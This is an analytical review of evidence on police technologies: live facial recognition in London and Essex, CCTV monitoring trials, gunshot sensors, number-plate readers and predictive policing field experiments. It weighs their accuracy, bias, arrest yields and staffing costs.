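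Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Black offenders who passed the cameras were more likely to be identified. This bias affects people whom police have a reason to look for, but it still means that of two people wanted for the same offence, the Black one is more likely to be caught. Police also miss a larger share of the white people they are looking for.

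In the Cambridge study, four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. In the laboratory's test, the differences between groups became significant at thresholds of 50 and below. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 375 Black women, whereas the College of Policing suggests a rate below one in 1,000. The software also recognised Black women on the list slightly less often than average.

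Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts within nine days, while a spokesperson cited the potential bias. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* explains why the force kept its threshold at 55. The government's police science adviser calculated that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alerts by 0.23 percentage points. In a crowd of 30,000 that includes 20 people on the watchlist, the lower threshold would find about a third of a person more on average and produce dozens more false alerts. A short watchlist would produce far fewer, since the adviser's figure appears to come from the test with 180,000 images.

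In London, eight of the ten people whom the software misidentified between September 2024 and September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That reply is hard to accept without knowing how many of the people scanned were Black. About one in seven Londoners is Black, but even if 40% of those scanned were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times. The make-up of the watchlist may explain part of the imbalance. Software most often confuses people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software treated every pair of faces alike.

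### London from the trials to routine use

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and had run ten trials by 2019. Two University of Essex researchers, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, watched the last six. Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of 42 matches were correct. The force, which had commissioned the research, criticised the findings.

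In Fussey and Murray's breakdown, operators rejected 16 of the 42 matches by eye and sent officers after the other 26 people. Officers lost four of them in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. The headline figure of 81% inaccurate therefore counts as errors four people whose identity nobody established. But nearly two thirds of the stops were mistakes, so the operators' check had let through many poor matches.

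False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The first figure rests on only eight alerts, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Better software probably explains much of it. The force now also sets its threshold at 0.64 for most deployments.

The force's first annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force carried out 203 deployments and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. An average deployment scanned about 15,500 faces and produced ten alerts and just under five arrests. The false alerts were about 0.0003% of faces scanned but 0.5% of alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) adds that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly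 flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The table lists these figures alongside others from separate periods. The January 2026 row totals the entries in the Metropolitan Police log, and five of those deployments were also part of the Croydon pilot. The last row comes from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

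| Force and period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts per deployment | Arrests per deployment | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | 203 | 3,147,436 | 10.2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| London, January 2026 | 21 | about 307,000 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | over 470,000 | not given | 7.2 | 1 |
| Essex, August 2024 to August 2025 | 76 | 2,586,230 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
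| Essex, from April 2026 | 22 | 353,000 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 0 |

Figures for the calendar year 2025 overlap with the annual report by about nine months, so adding them together would count those months twice. For 2025, Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 231 deployments and 1,130 arrests, while the South East Londoner gives 1,010 arrests. The lower count may leave out Croydon's fixed cameras, which led to over 100 arrests in the last three months of that year, but this is a guess.

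Most of the arrests did not solve a crime. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the people arrested in the annual report's period were wanted by the courts. Police usually already knew what these people were accused of, so arresting them would do little for the clearance rate. The arrest may still matter a great deal to a victim whose case can't go ahead until the defendant appears in court.

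### Where the cameras find people

If the earlier arithmetic is right, arrests should depend on how many wanted people walk past rather than on how many faces the cameras scan. The Metropolitan Police log for 2026 supports this:

| Place and date in 2026 | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tottenham Court Road, 23 April | 55,970 | 14 | 3 |
| Brixton Road, 14 May | 39,729 | 25 | 15 |
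| Leicester Square, 6 August | 28,189 | 1 | 1 |
| Highbury Corner, 25 August | 8,546 | 19 | 8 |
| Leytonstone, 5 August | 1,699 | 0 | 0 |

Highbury Corner had more alerts than Tottenham Court Road, from less than a sixth as many faces. These are deliberately contrasting examples, and one afternoon may not be typical of its site. But a force that wants more arrests would probably do better to choose its streets carefully than to look for the biggest crowds.

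The Notting Hill Carnival draws a huge crowd and a large police presence. On 30 and 31 August 2026, cameras at four sites there scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts, one of them false. Officers made 129 arrests, up from 61 the year before.

### The Croydon pilot

Croydon had the highest arrest rate in the first table. The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture at both ends of the high street, and staff monitored the alerts remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere. Of the 173 arrests, 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions. The force reports that 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon.

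The 10.5% fall in recorded crime is much weaker evidence, because the force gave no comparison area. Suppose Croydon had 1,000 crimes in the earlier period and 895 during the pilot. If crime in similar town centres without the cameras fell by 8%, Croydon would have had 920 crimes without them, and the cameras could have prevented only 25. If crime in those places rose by 3%, the cameras might have prevented 135.

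Croydon was also a poor place for a simple before-and-after test. Police chose it because crime was high, and places with unusually high crime often improve without any new measures. Extra officers were on the street during every operation, and their presence alone may have deterred offenders. Vans with facial recognition cameras had also been visiting Croydon since at least the start of 2024, so the comparison is partly between cameras on vans and cameras on lampposts.

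The Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology. But Essex Police sent its vans out for short periods, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### The critics and the High Court

Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues that the force has expanded the technology without proving that it works or saying what it costs. The force ran three deployments in 2020 and 231 in 2025. She also doubts the force's claim that it tailors each watchlist to its place and purpose, and compares the method to a fishing trawler. The log contains some evidence for her doubt. On 6 January 2026, police used a list of 16,843 people in Ilford and one of 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. The contents may have differed more than the totals, but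 lists drawn up for two distant suburbs would not normally be so close in size.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people whom the software flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is consistent with the force's own figures, in which 1,115 of the 2,077 alerts did not lead to an arrest. In many of those cases, officers stopped people such as registered sex offenders to check that they were obeying court orders. Such a check may have value without an arrest, as when officers in Lewisham found a man using an app that hid his browsing history, in breach of a court order. He is now serving 20 months in prison.

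Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and found no clear evidence of operational benefit, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* reports that they also objected that London's "trials" were really active policing, with legal consequences for the people arrested. The London trials they studied ended in 2019, so their finding doesn't show whether the much more accurate system of 2026 is useful.

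Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime worker whom the cameras misidentified near London Bridge in February 2024, took the Metropolitan Police to court with Big Brother Watch's support. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the High Court ruled in April 2026 that the force's policy complied with human rights law. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* presents the judgment as a victory for public safety and adds that the technology saves officer time and money. The ruling concerns the policy's lawfulness, so the claim about savings needs separate evidence.

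### What an arrest costs

That evidence is missing. The Mayor of London told Garbett that the force does not collate the costs of facial recognition because it uses the cameras as part of wider operations. The force also declined to tell her how many officers had attended in total, on average or at one particular deployment. It disclosed that software and equipment had cost an estimated £500,000 by 2023. Spread over the more than 2,100 arrests between the start of 2024 and April 2026, that would be less than £240 per arrest, though the force has probably bought more equipment since.

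Staff almost certainly cost more. The calculation is:

officer hours per arrest = officers × hours on duty ÷ arrests

The deployments in January 2026 lasted five hours on average. If ten officers attend, and briefing and setup add two hours, a deployment takes about 70 officer hours. At London's average of 4.7 arrests per deployment, each arrest takes about 15 officer hours, or £600 at £40 an hour. With 20 officers, each arrest takes about 30 officer hours and costs £1,200. At Essex's earlier rate of 1.6 arrests per deployment, each arrest would take about 44 officer hours with ten officers and 88 with 20. These figures exclude the time spent taking the suspect into custody and preparing the case.

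These sums may overstate the officer time the cameras require. Some of the officers are from the local neighbourhood team and might have been patrolling the same street anyway, where their presence also deters crime. The most important factor is how long police would otherwise have spent looking for the same people. If finding a man who missed his court date usually takes four visits by two officers at two hours each, the old method takes 16 officer-hours, about the same as the cameras with ten officers. If nobody would have looked for him at all, the cameras save no time but lead to an arrest that would not have happened. The force could settle much of this by recording officer hours for a few months and comparing them with the work of its ordinary warrant teams.

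### Few alerts to check, many officers to provide

London's logs are strong evidence that surveillance can produce few enough alerts for staff to review. In January 2026, the software raised 200 alerts in 106 hours, or about one every half hour. If an operator needs 30 seconds to compare the two faces in each alert, checking takes less than 2% of their time. One person in a central control room could handle alerts from many sites.

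Operators spend so little time checking matches because the software looks for specific faces, the match threshold is high and the watchlist is short compared with the population. London's list of 17,000 people is longer than Essex's but equals only about 0.2% of the city's population. If police added millions of passport photographs, or lowered the threshold to catch people they now miss, the operators' workload could rise quickly.

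Of the 200 alerts in January, 112 led to an arrest, 23 to some other outcome and 65 to no action. Only two were false, so officers on the street spent time on 63 correct alerts that led to no action. The log has only one apparently correct alert that nobody confirmed, which suggests that officers reached almost everyone. They could do this because the force runs the cameras only when a team is waiting nearby. The shortage of officers therefore limits how long the cameras run, rather than leaving alerts unanswered.

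Running the cameras around the clock would be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post continuously takes about five full-time officers. A team of six at a single site would need around 30, and those on duty at 4am would often be waiting on empty streets. Police could instead send alerts to the nearest patrol, but a wanted man walking through a shopping street is gone within minutes, and on a Friday night that patrol may be dealing with a fight.

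London police show no sign yet of running out of people to find. The watchlist grew from about 16,800 at the start of January to 18,500 in early September, although police were arresting more than 100 people from it in a typical month. Some of that growth may come from wider criteria for inclusion. More officers would probably lead to more arrests for some time, if there were also enough custody cells and court dates.

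## Field trials of cameras, gunshot sensors and facial recognition

Researchers have run many studies with the comparison area that the Croydon pilot lacked, most of them on ordinary street cameras.

### Forty years of camera studies

*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 studies from 40 years of research. On average, crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37%, and smaller in residential areas, at about 12%. The review found no significant effect in town centres or on violent crime.

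Even the car-park result may not be due to cameras alone. In their paper on Newark, Piza and colleagues note that owners of the car parks in earlier reviews had also improved lighting or fencing or hired guards. They also cite a later car-park study that found a significant fall in vehicle crime when comparing one year with the next, but not when testing for a break in the monthly trend.

Camera schemes had larger effects when staff actively monitored the cameras than when the cameras only recorded. This supports the idea that cameras depend on people to watch and respond, though towns that pay for operators may also put more police in the same streets. A British interview study that Piza and colleagues cite also supports this idea. Most prisoners in the study did not see cameras as a serious threat and worried more about whether police would respond. Those whom footage had helped to catch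 or convict took cameras more seriously.

### The Newark trial

In 2011, the Newark police tested the effect of adding staff to their existing camera system. The cameras alone had achieved little. An analysis of the first 73 cameras had found a significant fall in car theft but not in the other two crimes it covered.

Piza and colleagues used 38 clusters of neighbouring cameras, with 64 cameras in total. They paired clusters that had similar levels of calls about violence, disorder and drugs, then picked one from each pair at random. An extra operator watched only the 19 chosen clusters. Two unmarked patrol cars responded only to incidents that this operator reported, and the operator radioed the cars' supervisor directly instead of joining the dispatch queue. The two regular operators watched the rest of the city's cameras and reported incidents as usual. The trial ran from 8pm to midnight,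 Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks.

The operator reported 74 incidents, and officers took action on 64 of them (86%), making 39 arrests. The same clusters had produced four reports in the same weeks of the previous year. The table shows how calls to the police from the chosen clusters changed relative to the others. These calls exclude the operator's reports, so extra watching could not inflate the counts.

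| Period compared | Violence | Disorder | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evenings, 8pm to midnight | −48% | −49% | −6% (not significant) |
| Whole days, Wednesday to Saturday | −40% | −33% (not significant) | −27% (not significant) |
| All 11 weeks | −22% (not significant) | −41% | −12% (not significant) |

The lack of a clear effect on drugs is odd, because 55 of the 74 reports were about drugs. Piza and colleagues suggest that dealers could move out of the camera's view, and that breaking up street dealing may have prevented related violence and disorder.

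The benefits did not last. Over the following 11 weeks, violence was 2% lower in the chosen clusters than in the others and disorder was 18% higher, but neither difference was significant. Some disorder seems to have moved to nearby blocks during the trial evenings, although disorder in those blocks fell over the full 11 weeks.

### How far to trust the Newark results

The halving of violence is based on small numbers. During trial hours, calls about violence fell from 40 to 25 in the chosen clusters and rose from 21 to 34 in the comparison clusters. Nearly half of the divergence comes from the rise in the comparison clusters. The chosen clusters also started with almost twice as many calls, and unusually high counts tend to fall anyway. The statistical model adjusts for the earlier counts, but it is based on only 38 clusters.

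Piza and colleagues estimate that the trial prevented 58 violent incidents during trial hours, including some in surrounding blocks. This assumes that violence in all these places would otherwise have risen by 62%, as it did in the comparison clusters. They acknowledge that the trial was too small, with only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Effects found in studies that small are often overestimated.

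The number of evenings the team worked is also unclear. Four evenings a week for 11 weeks makes 44 shifts, but the grant paid for only 20, and budget cuts prevented the department from funding more. If each shift took six people, the trial used 480 staff hours for 20 shifts or 1,056 for 44. That is 12 to 27 hours per arrest, or 8 to 18 per violent incident prevented if the estimate of 58 prevented incidents is right.

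In a 2016 cost-benefit analysis, *The Financial Implications of Merging Proactive CCTV Monitoring and Directed Police Patrol*, several of the same researchers concluded that the approach could be worth its cost for police departments that already have cameras. That conclusion depends on the trial's uncertain estimate of how much crime the approach prevented.

### Watching or responding?

The trial reasonably supports the claim that staffing limited what the cameras achieved in Newark, since the cameras were already there and adding people changed the results. But it can't separate the effect of review capacity from that of response capacity, because it added the operator and the patrol cars at the same time. Separating the two would have required four groups: one with neither, one with only the operator, one with only the cars, and one with both.

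The operators' complaints about the dispatch queue suggest that they would have achieved much less without the cars. But the cars might have reduced crime without an operator, since patrols in hot spots do so even when nobody is watching a screen. The trial had no group in which the same two cars simply patrolled, so it could not test this. The cars were unmarked to limit the effect of their presence, but people on the street may soon have recognised them.

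The extra operator was also new to the job. Piza and colleagues note that operators tend to become less vigilant after a long time in a control room, so a permanent scheme might have produced fewer reports. Departments could avoid some of the extra staffing cost by watching fewer places. Chicago police, for example, gave operators a daily list of about a dozen camera locations to watch.

### Gunshot sensors and slower emergency calls

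Newark reserved officers for the incidents its operator found, but police have usually responded to gunshot sensors with the same patrols that answer emergency calls. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up a bang, software locates it, and a reviewer at the company checks the recording before police get an alert. The main attraction is that the sensors can detect gunfire that residents don't report. Residents report only about 12% of gunfire, according to a study of Washington and Oakland.

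Chicago installed gunshot sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts in 2017 and 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used the staggered rollout to compare changes in districts with sensors to changes in districts without them. For emergency calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

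According to a draft of the paper (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024), the most urgent calls took an average of about five minutes to dispatch and 13 minutes to reach, so the delays come to about one minute for dispatch and just under two for arrival. Only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls, which would be about two a day across the 12 districts.

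The draft also explains why a sensor would delay the response to a burglary. Chicago had around 70 sensor dispatches a day, each taking about 20 minutes on the scene. With three or four officers usually attending, this used about 75 officer hours a day. The delays were worse when officers were scarce:

| Officers on duty in the district that day | Delay in dispatch | Delay in arrival |
|---|---|---|
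| More than usual | 14% | 8% |
| Fewer than usual | 27% | 17% |

The delay formula predicts this pattern. Each additional alert in a district was also associated with a six-second rise in that day's average dispatch time. At an average of six alerts a day, that comes to 36 seconds, more than half of the total delay.

The findings have some weaknesses. Officers failed to record their arrival in about 45% of calls, although dispatch times were complete. Police also opened the city's real-time crime centres around the time they installed the sensors, but Topper and Ferrazares got similar results after allowing for the centres. When they left out the districts that never received sensors, they still estimated a delay, but it was no longer statistically significant. Even so, the link between the delay and the number of officers on duty makes a staffing explanation fairly convincing.

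### Smaller workloads and different priorities

The burden differs between cities, depending on the number of alerts and the priority police give them. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* found that a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, added only 2.3 police deployments a day, raising deployments at the same priority level by about 2% across the city. Durham gave gunshot alerts the same priority as household alarms, whereas Chicago ranked them with life-threatening emergencies. A lower priority protects other callers but slows the response to gunshots, which the sensors are meant to speed up.

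*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compared areas of Detroit that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls rose by 322%, but police travel times did not change significantly. Travel time may leave out the wait for an available police car, which accounted for much of the delay in Chicago. Other top-priority calls fell by 10.4% in the areas with sensors, which would have freed some officers.

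Violent crime in those areas fell by 6.5%, while nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%. Both results are only weakly significant, so it would be inconsistent to credit the sensors with the fall and dismiss the rise as chance. Clearance rates did not change.

### More guns recovered, but no fall in shootings

The largest evaluations found that gunshot sensors helped police collect evidence but not prevent shootings. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, compared districts with sensors to weighted combinations of other districts, using data from 2008 to 2019. Police recovered about 11% more guns where they had sensors. The sensors had no significant effect on fatal shootings, other shootings, overall gun crime or calls about gunfire. Topper and Ferrazares similarly found no lasting change in gun arrests, solved gun crimes or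 the number of victims.

In Kansas City, police collected more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, in the area with sensors, but shootings and gun robberies did not fall. Connealy and colleagues report that residents there made 22% fewer calls about gunfire. This could mean there was less shooting, or that residents stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police. Since crimes with confirmed victims did not fall, the second explanation is at least as plausible.

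Recovering more guns might still prevent shootings in the long run, and shell casings can link crimes committed with the same weapon. But the earlier study of Chicago case files found no improvement in solving shootings. In a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen (2025) argues that results depend on whether a department can respond to alerts and process ballistic evidence quickly.

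Two studies found much better results. Gun assaults fell by 46% in the parts of Cincinnati with gunshot sensors, and violent gun crime fell by 24% in the parts of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that had them. Dennis Mares, a criminologist at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, worked on both studies. His results are not always favourable, as his two earlier studies in St. Louis found no fall in violence. Still, other researchers need to repeat the findings before police elsewhere rely on them.

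### The vendor's case

SoundThinking denies that ShotSpotter alerts delay help for other callers. In *Does ShotSpotter increase response times to other 911 calls?*, the company answers "To the contrary" and cites faster responses to shootings. In Kansas City, for example, the system detected gunfire a median of 93 seconds before the first emergency call. But this evidence covers only gunfire, and officers can reach shootings sooner while reaching burglaries later. Chicago's data are consistent with both effects.

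SoundThinking's strongest argument for its gunshot sensors is that faster help saves lives. Its paper *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate, published in a newspaper opinion piece, that the sensors saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The researchers compared shootings on either side of district boundaries and found that the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the side with sensors. They estimated a roughly three-in-four chance that the technology saves lives on this scale.

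If that estimate is right, the lives saved could easily outweigh two lost arrests a day. But a fall in the death rate from 17% to 13% should have reduced fatal shootings by about a quarter, and Connealy and colleagues found no such reduction in data up to 2019. The company also cites research that found faster treatment of gunshot victims in Camden, New Jersey, but according to Vital City, the same research found no effect on deaths.

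SoundThinking also says that sensors find victims when nobody calls the police. This must happen sometimes, but it was rare in Durham. People called the police about 50 of the 52 incidents in the pilot area in which someone was wounded or killed. The sensors raised an alert for 26 of the 52, including at most two that nobody called about.

### What happened when Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its contract for gunshot sensors in September 2024, which made it possible to test the effect of removing them. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times for those calls should have improved most in the areas where the sensors had been.

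The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that, in areas that had sensors, police responded to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire an average of 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the switch-off than in the six months before. SoundThinking objected that this compares summer with winter, when police are less busy, and that response times also improved by about two minutes in areas that never had sensors. Both objections are fair, so 4.2 minutes is not a reliable estimate of the effect of removing the system.

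The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which accounts for seasonal differences. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about one and a quarter minutes is similar in size to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found, and in the same direction. These figures don't support SoundThinking's claim that a proper year-on-year comparison would have shown almost no effect.

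The company also complains that the project left out gunshot calls. Leaving them out makes sense because the project examines how alerts affect everyone other than shooting victims, though it would be a serious omission in a study of whether sensors help those victims. A better objection is that the areas are not comparable. The sensors were mostly in places with more violence, and violent crime there fell by 11.3% between the two periods. Fewer emergencies would have freed officers even if the sensors had stayed on. The project does not adjust for this, so its results add only modest support to the earlier study.

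Murder was falling across the country and might have fallen further in Chicago with the sensors, so the fall in violence there doesn't show that the sensors were useless, either.

### Number-plate readers: alerts with an obvious response

Officers who respond to a gunshot alert often find an empty street. When a plate reader in a patrol car detects a stolen vehicle, the officer knows which vehicle to look for and is close enough to stop it. One might therefore expect plate readers to make better use of limited patrol time than gunshot sensors.

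The criminologists Cynthia Lum and Christopher Koper led several of the main trials. In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Lum and colleagues randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia and found no measurable effect on crime. At the time, police had few readers and mostly checked plates against lists of stolen cars, so the trial is weak evidence about today's networks of fixed cameras.

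In a randomised trial in Mesa, Arizona, Koper, Taylor and Woods compared officers using licence plate readers with officers who checked plates by hand. The readers let officers check far more plates and find more stolen cars. Yet car theft seemed to fall only where officers checked by hand, and then only briefly. This may be because those officers spent more time visibly working in the same streets.

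License plate readers can also help detectives after a crime. A 2019 study by Koper and Lum, *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, found tentative signs of higher clearance rates for car theft and robbery. This is plausible when a witness remembers part of a plate, but the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial.

### Facial recognition across American cities

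No comparable randomised trial has shown whether facial recognition reduces crime. The broadest evidence comes from two studies led by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson, which compare American cities where police use it with those where they don't. American police mostly use the software to search for a face after a crime, so the results don't apply directly to London's live cameras.

*Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. After police adopted facial recognition, rates of serious violence and homicide fell relative to other cities, and they fell most in the cities that adopted it early. The researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. But in an earlier study of a different sample, *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (2022), they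 found wider disparities in arrests between Black and white people where police used the technology.

Both studies record adoption only as yes or no. A small department that ran three searches a year would count the same as New York's, which ran thousands. Some departments also send pictures to a state or county agency that runs the search for them, so a city may appear not to use the technology when its detectives do. Such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect, and they are more misleading if they are more common in some kinds of city than others.

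Face searches alone probably couldn't noticeably reduce violence across a whole city, either. Even New York's searches produced only about 2,500 possible matches in a year, for all types of crime, in a city with tens of thousands of violent crimes. The searches could have a larger effect if they removed a few very active offenders from the streets. But departments that bought facial recognition early probably also invested early in cameras, crime analysts and other technology, and a yes-or-no measure of adoption can't separate the effects of those investments from the effect of the software.

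The two findings on race conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 study tracked changes in arrests for violent crime within cities, while the 2022 study compared a broader range of arrests between cities with and without the technology. Police have more discretion over whom to pursue for minor offences, so racial disparities in those arrests could widen without widening for murder or robbery. Black people are also overrepresented in mugshot databases, which may contribute to the disparities.

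Alternatively, cities that already had wider disparities may have been more likely to buy the software. To test these explanations, researchers would need to know when each department ran its searches, for which offences, and how many led to an arrest.

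## Trials and audits of predictive policing

Several researchers studying crime forecasts recorded both the places the forecasts identified and where officers went. This provides better evidence than comparing cities that own a technology with cities that don't, which can't show what police did with it.

### How software forecasts places

Most place-based systems divide a city into squares about the size of a block, score each square, and show patrols the ones with the highest scores. The founders of PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, borrowed the best-known model from the study of earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks. After a break-in, the risk to nearby homes similarly rises for days or weeks, often because the burglar returns to streets he knows.

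Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, calculate the expected number of crimes per day in each square as:

rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the extra risk fades.

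Suppose a quiet street averages one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01, and θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the expected rate triples to 0.03 a day. It falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to 0.01 after a month. Even at the peak, there is about a 97% chance of no burglary there that day. A busy street with a background rate of 0.04 ranks above the quiet one throughout, even if it has had no recent burglary.

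An ordinary hot-spot map would also show the busy street, so the software has to find noticeably more crime than the map does, and patrols have to be able to prevent some of that extra crime.

### Software against analysts in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested the model against working crime analysts in Kent, England, and in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. The analyst and the software each chose 20 squares, 150 metres on a side, usually for a 12-hour shift. The table shows the share of the targeted crimes that fell inside each set of squares when officers did not have the map of that set.

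| Police area | Analyst's squares | Software's squares | Squares chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 6.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 4.0% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 2.1% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

The software outperformed the analysts in all three places and saved them between one and a half and four hours of work a day. But the analysts were not hard to beat. Those in Los Angeles concentrated on the past week's crimes, and a simple map of the last seven days' crimes would have predicted 2.9% of crimes in the Southwest division, slightly more than the analyst did.

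The trial did not compare the software with a hot-spot map based on a full year of crime, which would have been a harder test. The software's choices probably resembled such a map, because 62% of the squares it selected in Southwest were still selected 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Its advantage may have come largely from using a longer crime history, which does not require an earthquake model. Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier tests on past data in which statistical models outperformed standard hot-spot maps.

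The Los Angeles trial also tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. A random draw each day decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were to spend spare time in the squares marked on their map. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols using the software's maps cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

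This does not show that the software's map prevented more crime than the analyst's. The estimated effect per minute of patrol was about twice as large with the software, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 7.4% also comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, and patrol time was not assigned at random. On a day with many burglaries and other calls, officers have less spare time for the squares, so days with more crime would have less patrol time even if patrols deterred nobody.

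Comparing the randomly assigned days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, police recorded about 5.6 of the targeted crimes a day whether officers had the software's map or the analyst's. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The same comparison isn't possible for Southwest because the published counts leave out some of the analyst's shifts. These figures show little sign of a benefit, though a small one is possible.

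Of the seven researchers, two had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisors, and two worked for the police forces involved. But they published enough detail for readers to check their claims, which few vendors do.

If the 7.4% figure is right, preventing one crime took about 1,000 minutes (17 hours) of patrol. That is a reasonable use of time that officers would otherwise spend driving around at random, but it is harder to justify if it delays their response to emergency calls.

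### What happened when patrols followed the forecasts

The Philadelphia police tried three ways of using forecasts from a program called HunchLab. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, supervisors told officers at the start of the shift which squares on the map the program had forecast for crime. The second group also had a marked car to patrol those squares, and the third had an unmarked car instead. The fourth carried on as usual. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the software, though several worked for the police department.

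The marked cars had the best results. Property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower than expected during the eight-hour shift. For the eight hours after the shift, the chance of any property crime there in a given week was about 40% lower. Neither result was statistically significant. Telling officers about the squares had no noticeable effect, and neither did the unmarked cars.

The areas were too small for a strong test. Each district had only three 500-foot squares, so Ratcliffe and colleagues also counted crimes in the squares around them. Even then, the five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in these areas during three months of day shifts, and 24 violent crimes during three months of evening shifts. Violence was higher in the districts with marked cars than in the comparison districts, but the counts are too small for this difference to mean much.

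The experiment also made the software less accurate. The software had to choose three squares in every district, even the quiet ones, and the developers added some randomness because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place. In the comparison districts, the forecast areas covered about 7% of the land and contained about 14% of the property crime.

Even if the 31% figure is right, preventing each crime would have taken a lot of patrol time. If the districts with marked cars would otherwise have had as much property crime as the comparison districts, each car prevented about four crimes in three months of eight-hour shifts, or one crime per roughly 170 car hours. That is ten times the Los Angeles estimate, though counting the benefit after the shift would lower it. The trial also had no group in which a marked car patrolled ordinary hot spots, so any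 benefit may have come from the car rather than the forecast.

European police have mostly used forecasts against burglary. In Amstelveen, in the Netherlands, police tested the aftershock idea, that one burglary makes others nearby more likely soon afterwards, without a complicated model. After each reported burglary in three neighbourhoods, two uniformed officers patrolled within 250 metres of it from 7am to 11pm for two days, a total of 64 officer hours per burglary. *Quasi-experimental Evaluation of Near Repeat Patrolling*, by Elffers, Peeters and colleagues, found that the patrols changed the pattern of repeat burglaries, but crime rates did not improve compared with another part of the city.

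The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested commercial software that raised an alert when a burglary seemed likely to be followed by another nearby. During a six-month pilot in 2015 and 2016, police responded by increasing the density of patrol cars in the alert areas by an average of 73%. Gerstner (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, concluded that the software could predict raised risk to a certain extent but that its preventive effect was moderate. The pilot had no randomly chosen comparison areas, so even a moderate effect is uncertain. The software was also of little use in the countryside, where burglaries were too scattered. In one rural district, only three of 69 burglaries happened in areas it covered.

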